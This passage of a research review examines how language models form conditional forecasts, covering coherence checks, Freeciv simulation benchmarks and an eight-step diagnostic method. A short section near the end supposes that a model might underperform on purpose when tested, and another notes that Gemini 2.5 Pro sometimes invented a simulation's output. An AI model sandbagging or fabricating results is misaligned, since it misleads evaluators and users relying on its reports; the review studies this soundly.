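|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 0.30, without the condition | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Forecast of 0.60, with the condition | 0.36 | 0.16 |

If the researchers score both forecasts against the altered world, the condition improves the score from 0.49 to 0.16. The score gets worse if they use the original world for both forecasts (from 0.09 to 0.36) or score each forecast against its own world (from 0.09 to 0.16).

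Claude Opus 4.5 had a gain of about −0.19, but Lee and colleagues do not say which outcomes they used for the placebo comparison. If they used the altered world throughout, the model's forecasts must have moved in the wrong direction or much too far. If they used the original world throughout, the model may have scored worse only because it responded to an event that did not happen there, and it might have responded by the right amount.

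On either of these readings, Claude Opus 4.5 did not ignore the condition. The square root of an average Brier score is a typical distance between forecasts and outcomes, and it was 0.41 without a condition and 0.60 with the real one. For forecasts to end up 0.19 further from the same outcomes, the model must have changed them by at least 19 percentage points, measured as a root mean square over all the questions. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring a model's response to a condition. However, the calculation assumes that both sets of forecasts were scored against the same outcomes. If Lee and colleagues scored each forecast against its own world, a model that repeated its first forecast could also have had a much worse score, because the altered world turned out differently.

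The control also leaves the results for the nine models uncertain, since some of them might respond to a placebo even if Claude Opus 4.5 does not. Lee and colleagues describe the conditional runs as demonstrations, not a fully powered benchmark, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested. Their pilot with ten people included only unconditional questions, so it can't show whether people would have done better or worse with the conditions.

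It is also unclear how far results from a game apply to real events. The rankings of 30 models on ordinary questions about the game had a correlation of 0.43 with their rankings on ForecastBench's questions about real data, so the two sets of questions seem to require some of the same skills. Nobody has made this comparison for conditional questions. Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, whereas real governments and companies can adapt to an event in unexpected ways.

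### Checks on conditional probabilities

Paleka and colleagues asked models about real events with a condition attached, but measured only whether the answers were coherent. Among their 2024 checks, the conditional check tests whether the probability of X times the probability of Y given X equals the probability of both. The expected-evidence check tests whether the forecasts for an event if the condition holds and if it doesn't, weighted by the probability of each case, average to the unconditional forecast.

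They asked for each probability separately, so a model could not adjust one answer to fit another. They counted a failure when the inconsistency was at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini failed, and how strongly inconsistency correlated with worse Brier scores across all the forecasters they tested.

| | Conditional check | Expected-evidence check |
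|---|---|---|
| o1-mini's failures on questions from forecasting platforms | 41% | 47% |
| o1-mini's failures on questions written from news articles | 66% | 45% |
| Correlation with Brier score, platform questions | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Correlation with Brier score, news questions | 0.71 | −0.11 |

Forecasters that did better on the conditional check were clearly more accurate, but thinking about conditions may not be why. Paleka and colleagues note that better models tend to be better at both, and that they tested only a limited range of forecasters. The weak results for the expected-evidence check are less reliable, because its correlation on platform questions was 0.77 when inconsistency was measured a second way.

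The failure rates show that o1-mini's conditional probabilities often conflicted with its other answers. They do not show which way it was wrong, because the measure of inconsistency is never negative. A conditional probability counts as a failure whether it is too close to the unconditional estimate or too far from it. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can pass the expected-evidence check by answering 50% to everything. This forecaster would fail the conditional check, since 0.5 times 0.5 is not 0.5.

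### Separate and shared conversations

Newer studies suggest that much of this incoherence arises because a model can't see its other answers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, took 30 scenarios from ForecastBench, such as whether a Spider-Man film will get a rating of 95% or higher on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. They tested three rules in ten scenarios each:

- The probabilities of all the possible results must add up to 1.
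- A rating of at least 95% can't be more likely than a rating of at least 90%.
- Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability.

When each question had its own chat, almost every combination of model and rule produced violations in more than half of the scenarios. Violations fell when the questions shared a chat, to 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one of 30 for Gemma 4 31B. They also fell for Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model that does not reason at length before answering.

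In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found a similar effect in a much larger experiment. They showed 15 models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next return would fall in various ranges. Each model answered 14 related questions, normally in separate sessions, for each of 100 combinations of stock and date.

Like Paleka and colleagues, they measure incoherence by the profit a trader could guarantee with a set of bets called a Dutch book, here per dollar bet. A profit of 0.002 means that the model could make its answers coherent by changing each by at most 0.2 percentage points. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for the most coherent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, to 0.199 for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores were much closer together, from 0.197 to 0.216. Asking GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions at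 once reduced its incoherence nearly to zero. Showing it two questions at a time made its answers more coherent if one event was the opposite of the other, but less coherent if the two events merely overlapped or excluded each other.

The questions about two stocks come closest to conditional forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about each stock separately and then about all 16 combinations of outcomes, such as both stocks falling sharply on the same day. Including the combinations increased the average guaranteed profit by 0.0024, which is more than the entire average in the basic experiment. Sets of the same size were also less coherent when their events were more closely linked, so the increase was not only due to the larger number of questions.

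Together with the answers about single stocks, these answers imply conditional forecasts such as P(second falls | first falls). One could compare those forecasts with how often the second stock fell when the first did, but Andrews and Sarkar report only whether the answers were coherent. A model that treated the two stocks as independent would have done perfectly on coherence, although share prices often move together.

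Andrews and Sarkar also added irrelevant notes to the questions, and the worst of these increased incoherence about tenfold. In one of the most harmful notes, a user claimed to know little about forecasting but to have a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. This looks like anchoring. If the note pulled every answer towards 70%, the probabilities of an event and its opposite would add up to more than 100%. The experiment did not include conditional pairs, so it does not show whether such a note would also shrink the gap between the two forecasts in a pair. Randomness explains little of the model's incoherence, because 95% of its answers were identical each time Andrews and Sarkar repeated a question.

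So anyone who wants coherent conditional forecasts from a model should probably ask for P(Y|X), P(Y|not X), P(X) and P(Y) in the same conversation. Even then, the model might make its answers coherent just by repeating P(Y) as both conditional probabilities.

### When does coherence improve accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues found that adjusting a model's forecasts to pass their checks did not make the forecasts more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, got better results by also using the reasoning behind the forecasts. A version of GPT-5.1 that could search the web answered each question from ForecastBench, along with a group of related questions written by another model, such as the question's opposite or a version with a higher threshold. They then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts in the group, with the reasoning for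 each, and produce a revised forecast.

On 1,587 test questions, this reduced the average Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138, an improvement of 9.3%. It also reduced violations of the rules of probability by 82% to 90%, depending on the rule. The alternatives they tried show where the improvement came from:

| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Revising related forecasts together, with their reasoning | −9.3% |
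| The same, without the reasoning | −2.7% |
| Averaging ten forecasts of the original question | −6.6% |
| Replacing the forecasts with the nearest consistent set | −2.8% |

The last method removed every violation but improved accuracy much less than the first, which left some violations in place. Most of the benefit seems to have come from considering the evidence for related questions together. This suggests that a model's conditional forecasts might also improve if it compared its reasons for the two branches instead of only making the numbers consistent. Yuan and colleagues did not test this. They studied opposites, complete sets of alternatives and thresholds, where logic alone determines how the probabilities must be related. They leave looser relationships, in which one event makes another more or less likely, to future research.

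### Updating on evidence

Besides checking coherence, Filbry and colleagues tested how accurately models update on evidence. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. A model received the starting probability of each class, the formulas for how likely each result was, and the results so far. It then estimated the probability of each class. As in the urn experiments with people, the correct answer could be calculated without outside knowledge.

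Without reasoning, all five models tested gave probabilities far from the correct ones. The newer models often picked the right class but gave it too much or too little probability, so their problem was not simply underinference. With reasoning switched on, newer models came very close to the correct answers, and Gemma 4 31B identified the proteins as well as a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly.

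A harder version had no exact formula for the answer, so a forecaster needed to run a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes invented the simulation's output. Its errors almost disappeared when Filbry and colleagues let it write and run a program.

This test measures accuracy and suggests that when a good reasoning model gives two equal forecasts, an inability to do the arithmetic is unlikely to be the reason. But the models had observed the experimental results and weren't asked to suppose them, and they didn't have to work out how the evidence bore on the answer. Someone asking about an embargo gives the model neither the result nor the formulas.

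### Conditional beliefs in a model's activations

A model's stated probabilities may differ from what its internal calculations represent. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) therefore studied activations, the numbers inside a model as it processes text. They trained a small program, called a probe, to classify statements from these activations as true, false or neither. They then gave the models sentences of the form "Given x, P", where x and P were statements about facts, and used the probe's probability for "true" as an estimate of the probability of P given x.

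For each fact P that a model seemed to believe, the researchers calculated how often it still seemed to believe P after they added another statement x that it did not reject. They call this share the belief's stability. The table gives the typical result for 12 open models. The last row shows how far the estimated probabilities were from the nearest coherent set.

| | Locations of cities | Uses of medicines | Definitions of words |
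|---|---|---|---|
| Average stability | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Distance from coherence, in percentage points | 1.5 | 5.2 | 6.2 |

These results point to a different problem from insensitivity. Most of the statements are barely related. Learning where one city is should rarely affect a belief about another, so the correct stability would usually be close to 1. A stability of 0.71 suggests that a model's internal estimates often change when they should not. A model could respond too much to irrelevant conditions and too little to relevant ones, and an average gap across many questions might hide both mistakes.

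The figures also depend heavily on how Dies and colleagues measured conditional beliefs. In their main method, any extra weight the probe gives to "neither" counts against a belief. With an alternative method, the stability scores were close to 1, although the two methods ranked beliefs similarly. They also tested how beliefs changed when a user repeatedly challenged the model. Among beliefs that the models held about equally strongly, the less stable ones changed more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the difference was statistically clear in only 11. None of these tests involved forecasts, and the newest model tested came out in March 2025.

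### The missing measurement

Some other studies do measure how strongly models respond to information. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) examines how far a model's probability moves after one sentence that should raise or lower it. It also describes EvolveCast, a benchmark in which models forecast an event before and after reading a news item, with the Metaculus community's forecasts as a reference. Both methods can show whether a response is small, and the second allows a comparison with people. But both test responses to new information, and people sometimes respond more to what they learn than to what they suppose.

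*If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) tested how language models judge sentences of the form "if A, then B". All the models judged a sentence more favourably when B was more probable given A. With plain prompts, the effect ranged from 0.21 per unit of P(B | A) for Qwen 72B to 0.65 for Llama 70B. The models' judgments also depended on whether A was relevant to B. These results make it less likely that models generally overlook the "if" part of a sentence, although judging whether a sentence is acceptable is easier than deciding how far a forecast should move.

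No published study seems to report the size of models' gaps across a set of real conditional pairs, or to compare them with people's gaps on the same pairs. The claim that language models are insensitive to conditions is therefore a conjecture with only indirect support. Numbers in a prompt can anchor models, and staff at the Forecasting Research Institute found that earlier AI systems did worse on conditional questions than on unconditional ones. But a model can also do badly on conditional questions because its gaps are too large or have the wrong sign. The positive gains in Freeciv, and probably the response of Claude Opus 4.5, are evidence against the strongest form of the conjecture, that models ignore conditions altogether.

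Existing forecasts might be enough for a first count of models' gaps. For the expected-evidence check, Paleka and colleagues asked most of their models for both branches of 500 pairs of related questions. They published the forecasts, so anyone could subtract one branch from the other and count how often the difference is close to zero. FutureSearch's tool also returns both branches, so it could provide the same numbers for newer systems. Neither source would show whether the gaps were too small, because the true gaps for real events are unknown.

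## How can the cause be identified in a given model?

A researcher could tell the four explanations apart by changing the question, because they predict different responses to such changes. Counting a model's small gaps would not be enough, since all four explanations can lead to the same pair of forecasts. The procedure below has eight steps. Repeated sampling, placebo conditions and forked simulations are established methods. The other steps are proposals adapted from experiments on people or related experiments on models, and nobody seems to have run the whole sequence.

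The example throughout is an embargo (X) that may cause a fuel shortage (M), which may bring down a government within a year (Y). The model gives Y a probability of 0.25 with the embargo and 0.22 without it, a gap of 0.03.

### Step 1: Measure the noise

Language models can give different answers to the same question. A researcher should therefore ask for each branch many times, in a new conversation each time, and compare the averages. If the answers have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the gap between two single answers has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so a gap of 3 points means very little. With 30 answers per branch, the standard error of the gap falls to about one point:

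4 × √(2 / 30) = 1.03

The researcher should also use several wordings, since a model may repeat the same answer to one wording and change it for another.

Without this step, a model that ignores the condition can look very responsive. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far of how models respond to conditions with observable effects. Like ForecastBench-Sim, it uses the strategy game Freeciv. Each saved game was continued in four copies: two without changes, one with a real edit and one with a placebo edit. The 11 kinds of edit included destroying cities, granting a technology and making a civilization more aggressive. Models forecast quantities such as the number of military units, with and without the edit. The table shows how much some models changed their forecasts, on a common scale, and how often a change was in the right direction.

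| Forecaster | Average change after a real edit | Average change after a placebo edit | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.17 | 0.17 | 63% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a game manual and tools | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 76% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models overreacted to the edits, but noise could produce a similar result. The models answered the questions with and without the edit separately, and the study did not measure how much their answers vary on the same question. If the standard deviation of those answers were 4 points, two of them would differ by 4.5 points on average. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual and tools could coordinate its two forecasts, and it hardly changed them after a placebo. But it also had more information about the game, so the comparison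 doesn't show whether noise explains the other models' results. If noise is the cause, the models' average response to a real edit could still be far too small, and only repeated sampling would show this.

### Step 2: Add controls

Three kinds of control help to interpret a small gap:

- **Placebo conditions**, such as the result of a school chess tournament in another country, show how much the mere presence of a condition changes the forecast.
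- **Logically forced pairs**, such as a party winning by at least five points and by at least one, have a gap that anyone who reads the question can work out.
- **Well-documented pairs** have a gap that researchers can estimate from long records, such as rain in two neighbouring towns.

A model that fails the forced pairs may not be processing the condition at all, and we would then learn little from the later steps. If it passes those but its gaps for the well-documented pairs are much too small, its insensitivity is probably general. If it passes all three, the explanation is more likely to be specific to the embargo question.

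Lee and colleagues have already run a placebo control on Claude Opus 4.5. In a related design, *CoRE* (2025) tests whether models can distinguish pairs of conditions that change the outcome of a story from pairs that do not. This task is easier than estimating a gap, but it is a useful check of whether the model can identify which conditions matter.

### Step 3: Vary the strength of the condition

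The researcher can replace "an embargo" with embargoes that cut the country's fuel imports by 10%, 50% and 90%. If fuel matters to the government's survival, the gap should grow with the size of the cut. An anchored model's gap would grow too slowly, while a model that doesn't represent how an embargo works might give the same gap each time or change it erratically. An unchanging gap can also come from a model that makes a typical adjustment whenever a condition sounds relevant, as people do when they overweight weak evidence.

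This step is a proposal for conditional pairs, but some of the edits in the Freeciv experiment resemble it. For personality traits, which run from 10 to 150, the real edit raised the trait by 90 and the placebo raised it by 3. The published averages combine these with other kinds of edit, so they don't show how the models responded to large and small changes in a single trait.

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What if Tomorrow is the World Cup Final?*, describe a similar insensitivity in models that forecast numerical series such as traffic. Models trained only on real events often give much the same forecast for every counterfactual condition, so the researchers added invented cases to the training data. These are not language models, but the example suggests that insensitivity to the condition could come from a lack of variety in the training data.

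### Step 4: Change what comes before the forecast

The researcher next asks for the same two forecasts in separate conversations, together, after the model has stated its unconditional estimate, and with a false estimate in the prompt. If the gap between the forecasts is large in separate conversations but shrinks once the model has stated its unconditional estimate, that estimate is probably acting as an anchor.

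Asking for both branches together may widen the gap between the forecasts, either because comparing them helps the model reason or because the format suggests that the answers should differ. Placebo pairs can distinguish these explanations, because a model that is only responding to the format will also give different forecasts with and without an irrelevant condition, such as the chess result.

The false estimate is useful because a model may have an unconditional estimate in mind even when it has not stated one. Suppose the prompt says that a random number generator produced a starting estimate of 10%, and in another conversation 60%. In the anchoring formula, where w is the weight on the evidence and L is the log-odds, the two answers for the same branch should differ by:

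L(answer after 60%) − L(answer after 10%) = (1 − w) × [L(60%) − L(10%)]

The term in square brackets is 2.60. If the model's forecast with the embargo is 0.22 after the low number and 0.45 after the high one, the difference between its answers is 1.07. The anchor's weight is then 1.07 / 2.60, or about 0.41.

A shared anchor cancels out of the log-odds difference between the branches, so this test has to measure the level of the forecasts rather than the difference. The anchor also has to be an obviously random number, so that there is no good reason for the forecasts to shift towards it.

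Using a false estimate to diagnose a conditional pair is a proposal.

### Step 5: Replace the supposition with news

In the human experiments, people who learned an election result responded to it much more than people who supposed it. To test a model for this difference, a researcher can ask it to suppose that an embargo begins in March, then show it a news report from March that one has begun. If the model's forecast changes much more in response to the report, the model may not have treated the supposition as true when forecasting.

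Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a prompt can only give a language model an observation, not make a fact true for it. The model then infers what kind of world would have produced that observation. They call this an observation conditional. For example, given the observation that a man has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model might infer that he is going home to his family. With the added information that he grew up there, it might instead infer that there had been an earthquake.

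A report of an embargo may similarly lead the model to infer that negotiations have failed or that a war is close, and either could threaten the government by itself. A report that there will be no embargo also conveys extra information, because newspapers seldom report the absence of something nobody had considered. The larger gap after a news report could therefore be a correct response to this information.

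A better comparison uses the same report, word for word, in two prompts. One presents it as real, and the other asks the model to suppose that it has appeared and is accurate. Because the details are identical, a larger gap when the report is presented as real is better evidence that supposing makes a difference. Repeating the comparison with a placebo report would show how much any news changes the forecast.

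Giving the model one report is probably better than giving it several. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compared models that saw only the latest news item with models that saw the whole sequence. Seeing the whole sequence didn't consistently help, and it often made larger models, such as Qwen-7B and Llama-8B, less likely to move in the same direction as human forecasters. These models are small by current standards, but the result is a reason to keep the reports short.

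No study appears to have tested whether models forecast differently when asked to suppose a condition than when told it is real. In the Freeciv experiment, the prompts presented each edit as a fact and updated the visible parts of the game report to match. No matching prompts asked the models to suppose the same edits.

### Step 6: Compute the gap from its links

To find out whether the model has knowledge that it doesn't use in its conditional forecasts, the researcher asks about each link separately, in new conversations. Suppose that the model gives these answers:

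- P(shortage | embargo) = 0.8
- P(shortage | no embargo) = 0.2
- P(government falls | shortage) = 0.7
- P(government falls | no shortage) = 0.1

If the embargo bears on the government's survival only through the shortage, the gap should be:

(0.8 − 0.2) × (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.36

The stated gap was 0.03, so the model appears to have relevant knowledge that it did not use.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that X acts on Y only through M, and that X reveals nothing else about Y. To check it, the researcher should ask about the government's chances with and without a shortage in each branch. Perhaps an embargo also rallies people behind the government. The model might then say 0.30 with a shortage and 0.05 without one if there is an embargo, and 0.70 and 0.10 if there isn't. The gap becomes:

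(0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05) − (0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.10) = 0.25 − 0.22 = 0.03

The stated forecasts would then have been right all along.

Each link is itself a conditional forecast, so whatever shrinks the stated gap may shrink the links as well. A computed gap much larger than the stated one is therefore fairly strong evidence that the model has knowledge it didn't use, but two small gaps don't prove that it lacks that knowledge. Asking how often past embargoes led to shortages can reduce this problem, because it doesn't require the model to suppose anything.

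The comparison of stated and computed gaps is a proposal, but Li and colleagues tested something similar. In one version of their task, models had to predict the state of the game at several points before giving a final forecast. In another, the models wrote a program that simulated the game. The researchers scored the predicted effects so that a perfect prediction gets 1 and always predicting no effect gets 0. The table shows the average scores.

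| Model | Free reasoning | Intermediate predictions first | Simulation program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.53 | −0.30 | −0.24 |
| Kimi K3 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.54 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | −0.43 | −0.43 | −0.56 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.42 | −0.44 | −0.61 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −0.41 | −0.46 | −0.64 |

Working through intermediate steps helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that it had some knowledge it did not use when reasoning freely. The steps did not help the other models, and the program made their predictions worse. GPT-5.6 Sol still did worse than predicting no effect, and its results come from only 30 saved games, compared with 190 for the other models.

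### Step 7: Supply the missing mechanism

If the model can't give sensible links, the researcher can explain them in a short passage, for example by stating that the country imports most of its fuel, its reserves would last two months and shortages there have led to mass protests. If the gap between the model's forecasts then widens, the model probably lacked this knowledge. If the model already gave good links in step 6, its forecasts should change little, unless the passage prompts it to use knowledge it already had.

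The model may also infer from the passage what answer the researcher expects. A second passage should therefore give a reason for a small gap, such as a neighbour with spare fuel and open pipelines. The gap should narrow if the model understands the mechanism, but will widen if the model treats any explanation as a hint to respond more strongly.

The closest existing experiment gave inconsistent results. Li and colleagues added notes explaining how each kind of edit works in the game, without saying how large the edit was or what happened next. With the whole game world visible, Qwen3.8-27B's score improved from −0.33 to −0.23 when the notes were added, but Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's fell from −0.58 to −0.68 and Gemma 4 31B's from −0.52 to −0.59. With only one civilization's view, both Qwen models improved by about 0.2, and in games with less familiar settings both got worse. Each comparison used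 at most 52 forecasts and measured accuracy, which doesn't show whether the notes made the models respond more to the edits.

The researchers also gave Qwen3.8-Flash-Next a set of notes from three other games. Its score improved by 0.24 for real edits and 0.25 for placebos. The notes evidently made its forecasts better in general without helping it distinguish an edit that matters from one that doesn't. A test of step 7 therefore needs placebo conditions too.

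### Step 8: Compare stated and true gaps

Using a set of different interventions in forked simulations, the researcher fits a line:

stated gap = constant + slope × true gap

A slope of 1 and a constant of zero mean that the model's gaps are the right size on average. A slope of 0.3 means that the stated gaps grow only 0.3 times as fast as the true ones, which can happen for different reasons. Suppose four interventions have true gaps of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. A model that states 0.03, 0.06, 0.09 and 0.12 has a slope of 0.3, and so does a model that states 0.25, −0.10, 0.35 and 0.20. The first model gets the relative sizes of the effects right but understates them all, as an anchored model would, and its stated gaps have a correlation of 1 with the true gaps. The second model estimates the individual effects poorly, and its correlation is only 0.2. Researchers should therefore report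 the correlation as well as the slope.

The true gaps also have to be accurate, because random error in them flattens the line. Suppose that the true gaps have a standard deviation of 0.20 and each outcome has about a 50% chance of happening. If the researcher plays each branch once and records a 0 or a 1, the difference between the branches has an error variance of 0.5. A model whose gaps are exactly right would then have an apparent slope of:

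0.20² / (0.20² + 0.5) = 0.07

With 200 runs of each branch, the error variance falls to 0.0025 and the apparent slope rises to 0.94. In the Freeciv experiment, 44% of the outcomes compared after a placebo edit differed from those in the unedited game, partly because any change can alter later random events. Li and colleagues estimate that, because of this randomness, even a forecaster who knew every effect exactly could score at most about 0.39.

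Forked simulations measure interventional gaps. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring observational gaps by running many simulated worlds and comparing those where X happened by itself with those where it did not. Their published data do not yet include this comparison. Forking a simulation is established practice, but no published study seems to have reported the slope.

### What each explanation predicts

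The table shows what to expect if only one explanation applies.

| Test | Real independence | Anchoring | Supposition not taken seriously | Weak causal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-documented pairs | Gaps of the right size | Gaps too small | Gaps too small | Gaps of the right size on familiar subjects |
| Stronger condition | Gap stays near zero | Gap grows too slowly | Gap grows too slowly | Gap is flat or erratic |
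| False estimate | Little change | Both forecasts move towards it | Little change | Forecasts may move towards it, for lack of a better basis |
| Same report, real instead of supposed | Gap stays near zero | Little change | Gap opens | Little change |
| Gap computed from links | Near zero | Larger than the stated gap, if the links are less anchored | Larger than the stated gap, if the links need no supposition | Near zero or unstable |
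| Mechanism supplied | Little change if it adds no new facts | Gap opens a little | Little change | Gap opens |
| Stated against true gaps | Both near zero | Low slope, high correlation | Low slope for suppositions, higher for reported events | Low correlation |

Some causes would produce the same result on a given test, so no single test can identify the cause. For example, a computed gap larger than the stated one counts against real independence but fits both anchoring and a failure to take the supposition seriously. The false estimate and the two versions of the report are the tests most likely to distinguish between those last two causes.

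### An invented example

The following results are invented to show how the tests work together. No real model produced them.

| Test | Invented result |
|---|---|
| 30 answers per branch | Gap of 0.03, with a standard error of 0.01 |
| Placebo condition | Gap of 0.00 |
| Forced pair | Correct |
| Well-documented pair with a gap of 0.40 | Stated gap of 0.12 |
| Embargo on 10%, 50% and 90% of fuel | Gaps of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04 |
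| False estimates of 10% and 60% | Forecasts of 0.24 and 0.27 with the embargo |
| Supposed report | Gap of 0.05 |
| Same report, presented as real | Gap of 0.27 |
| Gap computed from links | 0.36 |
| Mechanism supplied | Gap of 0.04 |
| Slope in forked simulations | 0.2 for supposed changes, 0.7 for reported ones |

The model gets the forced pair right, so it reads the conditions, and its small gap is not just noise. The outcome is unlikely to be independent of the condition, because the model's own links imply a gap of 0.36. Those links are also evidence against a weak causal model as the cause, as is the model's failure to respond when the researcher supplies the mechanism. Anchoring is weak, because the calculation in step 4 gives the false estimates a weight of only about 0.06.

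Presenting the report as real makes the largest difference, raising the gap from 0.05 to 0.27 without adding any details. The best explanation is therefore that this model gives suppositions too little weight. The gap is still 0.09 smaller than the computed one, possibly because the model also infers too little from news or because one of its links is too strong. A weak causal model would have been the better explanation if presenting the report as real had left the gap at 0.05, the links had been unstable, and stating the mechanism had raised the gap to 0.30.

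A result like this applies to only one question. To draw a conclusion about the model, the researcher would need to repeat the tests on many conditional pairs and write down the predictions beforehand, because with so many comparisons, a few will fit any explanation by chance.

### When the model doesn't believe the condition

A model may respond weakly to a report because it assigns a low probability to the report being true. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes informal tests in which text-davinci-002, an old OpenAI model, classified newspaper excerpts as authentic or not. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. It did so inconsistently, sometimes rejecting an article dated 2050 but accepting the same one dated 2100. Newer models may behave differently, but a report dated after a model's training data ends could still look like fiction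 or part of a test.

Doubt can make a small response reasonable. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives a formal account of people who respond less to the same information when it is more surprising, because they also consider a theory on which it tells them nothing. A simpler calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that a prompt would contain a report of X 90% of the time if X had happened and 1% of the time if it had not. If X had a probability of 0.10 beforehand, the report raises it to 0.91:

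0.10 × 0.90 / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.91

If X starts with a probability of 0.001, the same report raises it to just 0.08. If X would change the forecast of Y by 40 points, the report should change it by only about 3.

The researcher can check for this by asking the model how likely it is that X has happened, given the report. Hubinger and colleagues suggest making unlikely conditions more believable by adding further observations, such as coverage from several reliable sources. The supposed version of the report would need the same additions to keep the comparison in step 5 fair.

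### When the model remembers the outcome

Memory of what happened can also remove the gap between a model's conditional forecasts. A model that remembers that the government fell may give 0.95 in both branches, even if it understands why the embargo mattered. If it remembers that there was no embargo, it may treat a report of one as false. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, describe two ways in which earlier studies overestimated models' forecasting ability: some tested models on events from before their training data ended, and some let models search documents published after the outcome. They propose training forecasters on events that models recall poorly and on invented counterfactual events. Using unresolved questions for the diagnosis avoids both problems.

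### When the model underperforms on purpose

A model that recognises a test of strategic ability might have a reason to look less capable, and could give equal forecasts that it knows are wrong. In step 6, this behaviour would look like unused knowledge. None of the experiments described here tested for it.

One possible check is to compare the model's stated gaps with the advice it gives when nobody asks for a probability. In the Freeciv experiment, another AI system played the game with advice from several models. GPT-5.6 Sol was poor at predicting the effects of edits, but the player scored 1.4 points higher after 20 turns with Sol's advice than when it reviewed its own plan. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 3.0, so the advice may not have helped. Even a clear mismatch would not prove that a model was hiding its ability, because giving good advice and estimating the size of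 an effect are different skills.

### When several causes combine

Anchoring and a failure to take the supposition seriously could each halve the log-odds difference between the branches, together leaving a quarter of the correct difference. Removing only one cause would bring the difference up to half its correct size, and the researcher might wrongly blame the missing half on a weak causal model. To avoid this, the researcher should combine the most informative tests, for example by presenting the report as a supposition and as real, with and without the unconditional estimate in each case. If both causes are present, the difference will be largest when the report is presented as real and the estimate is absent.
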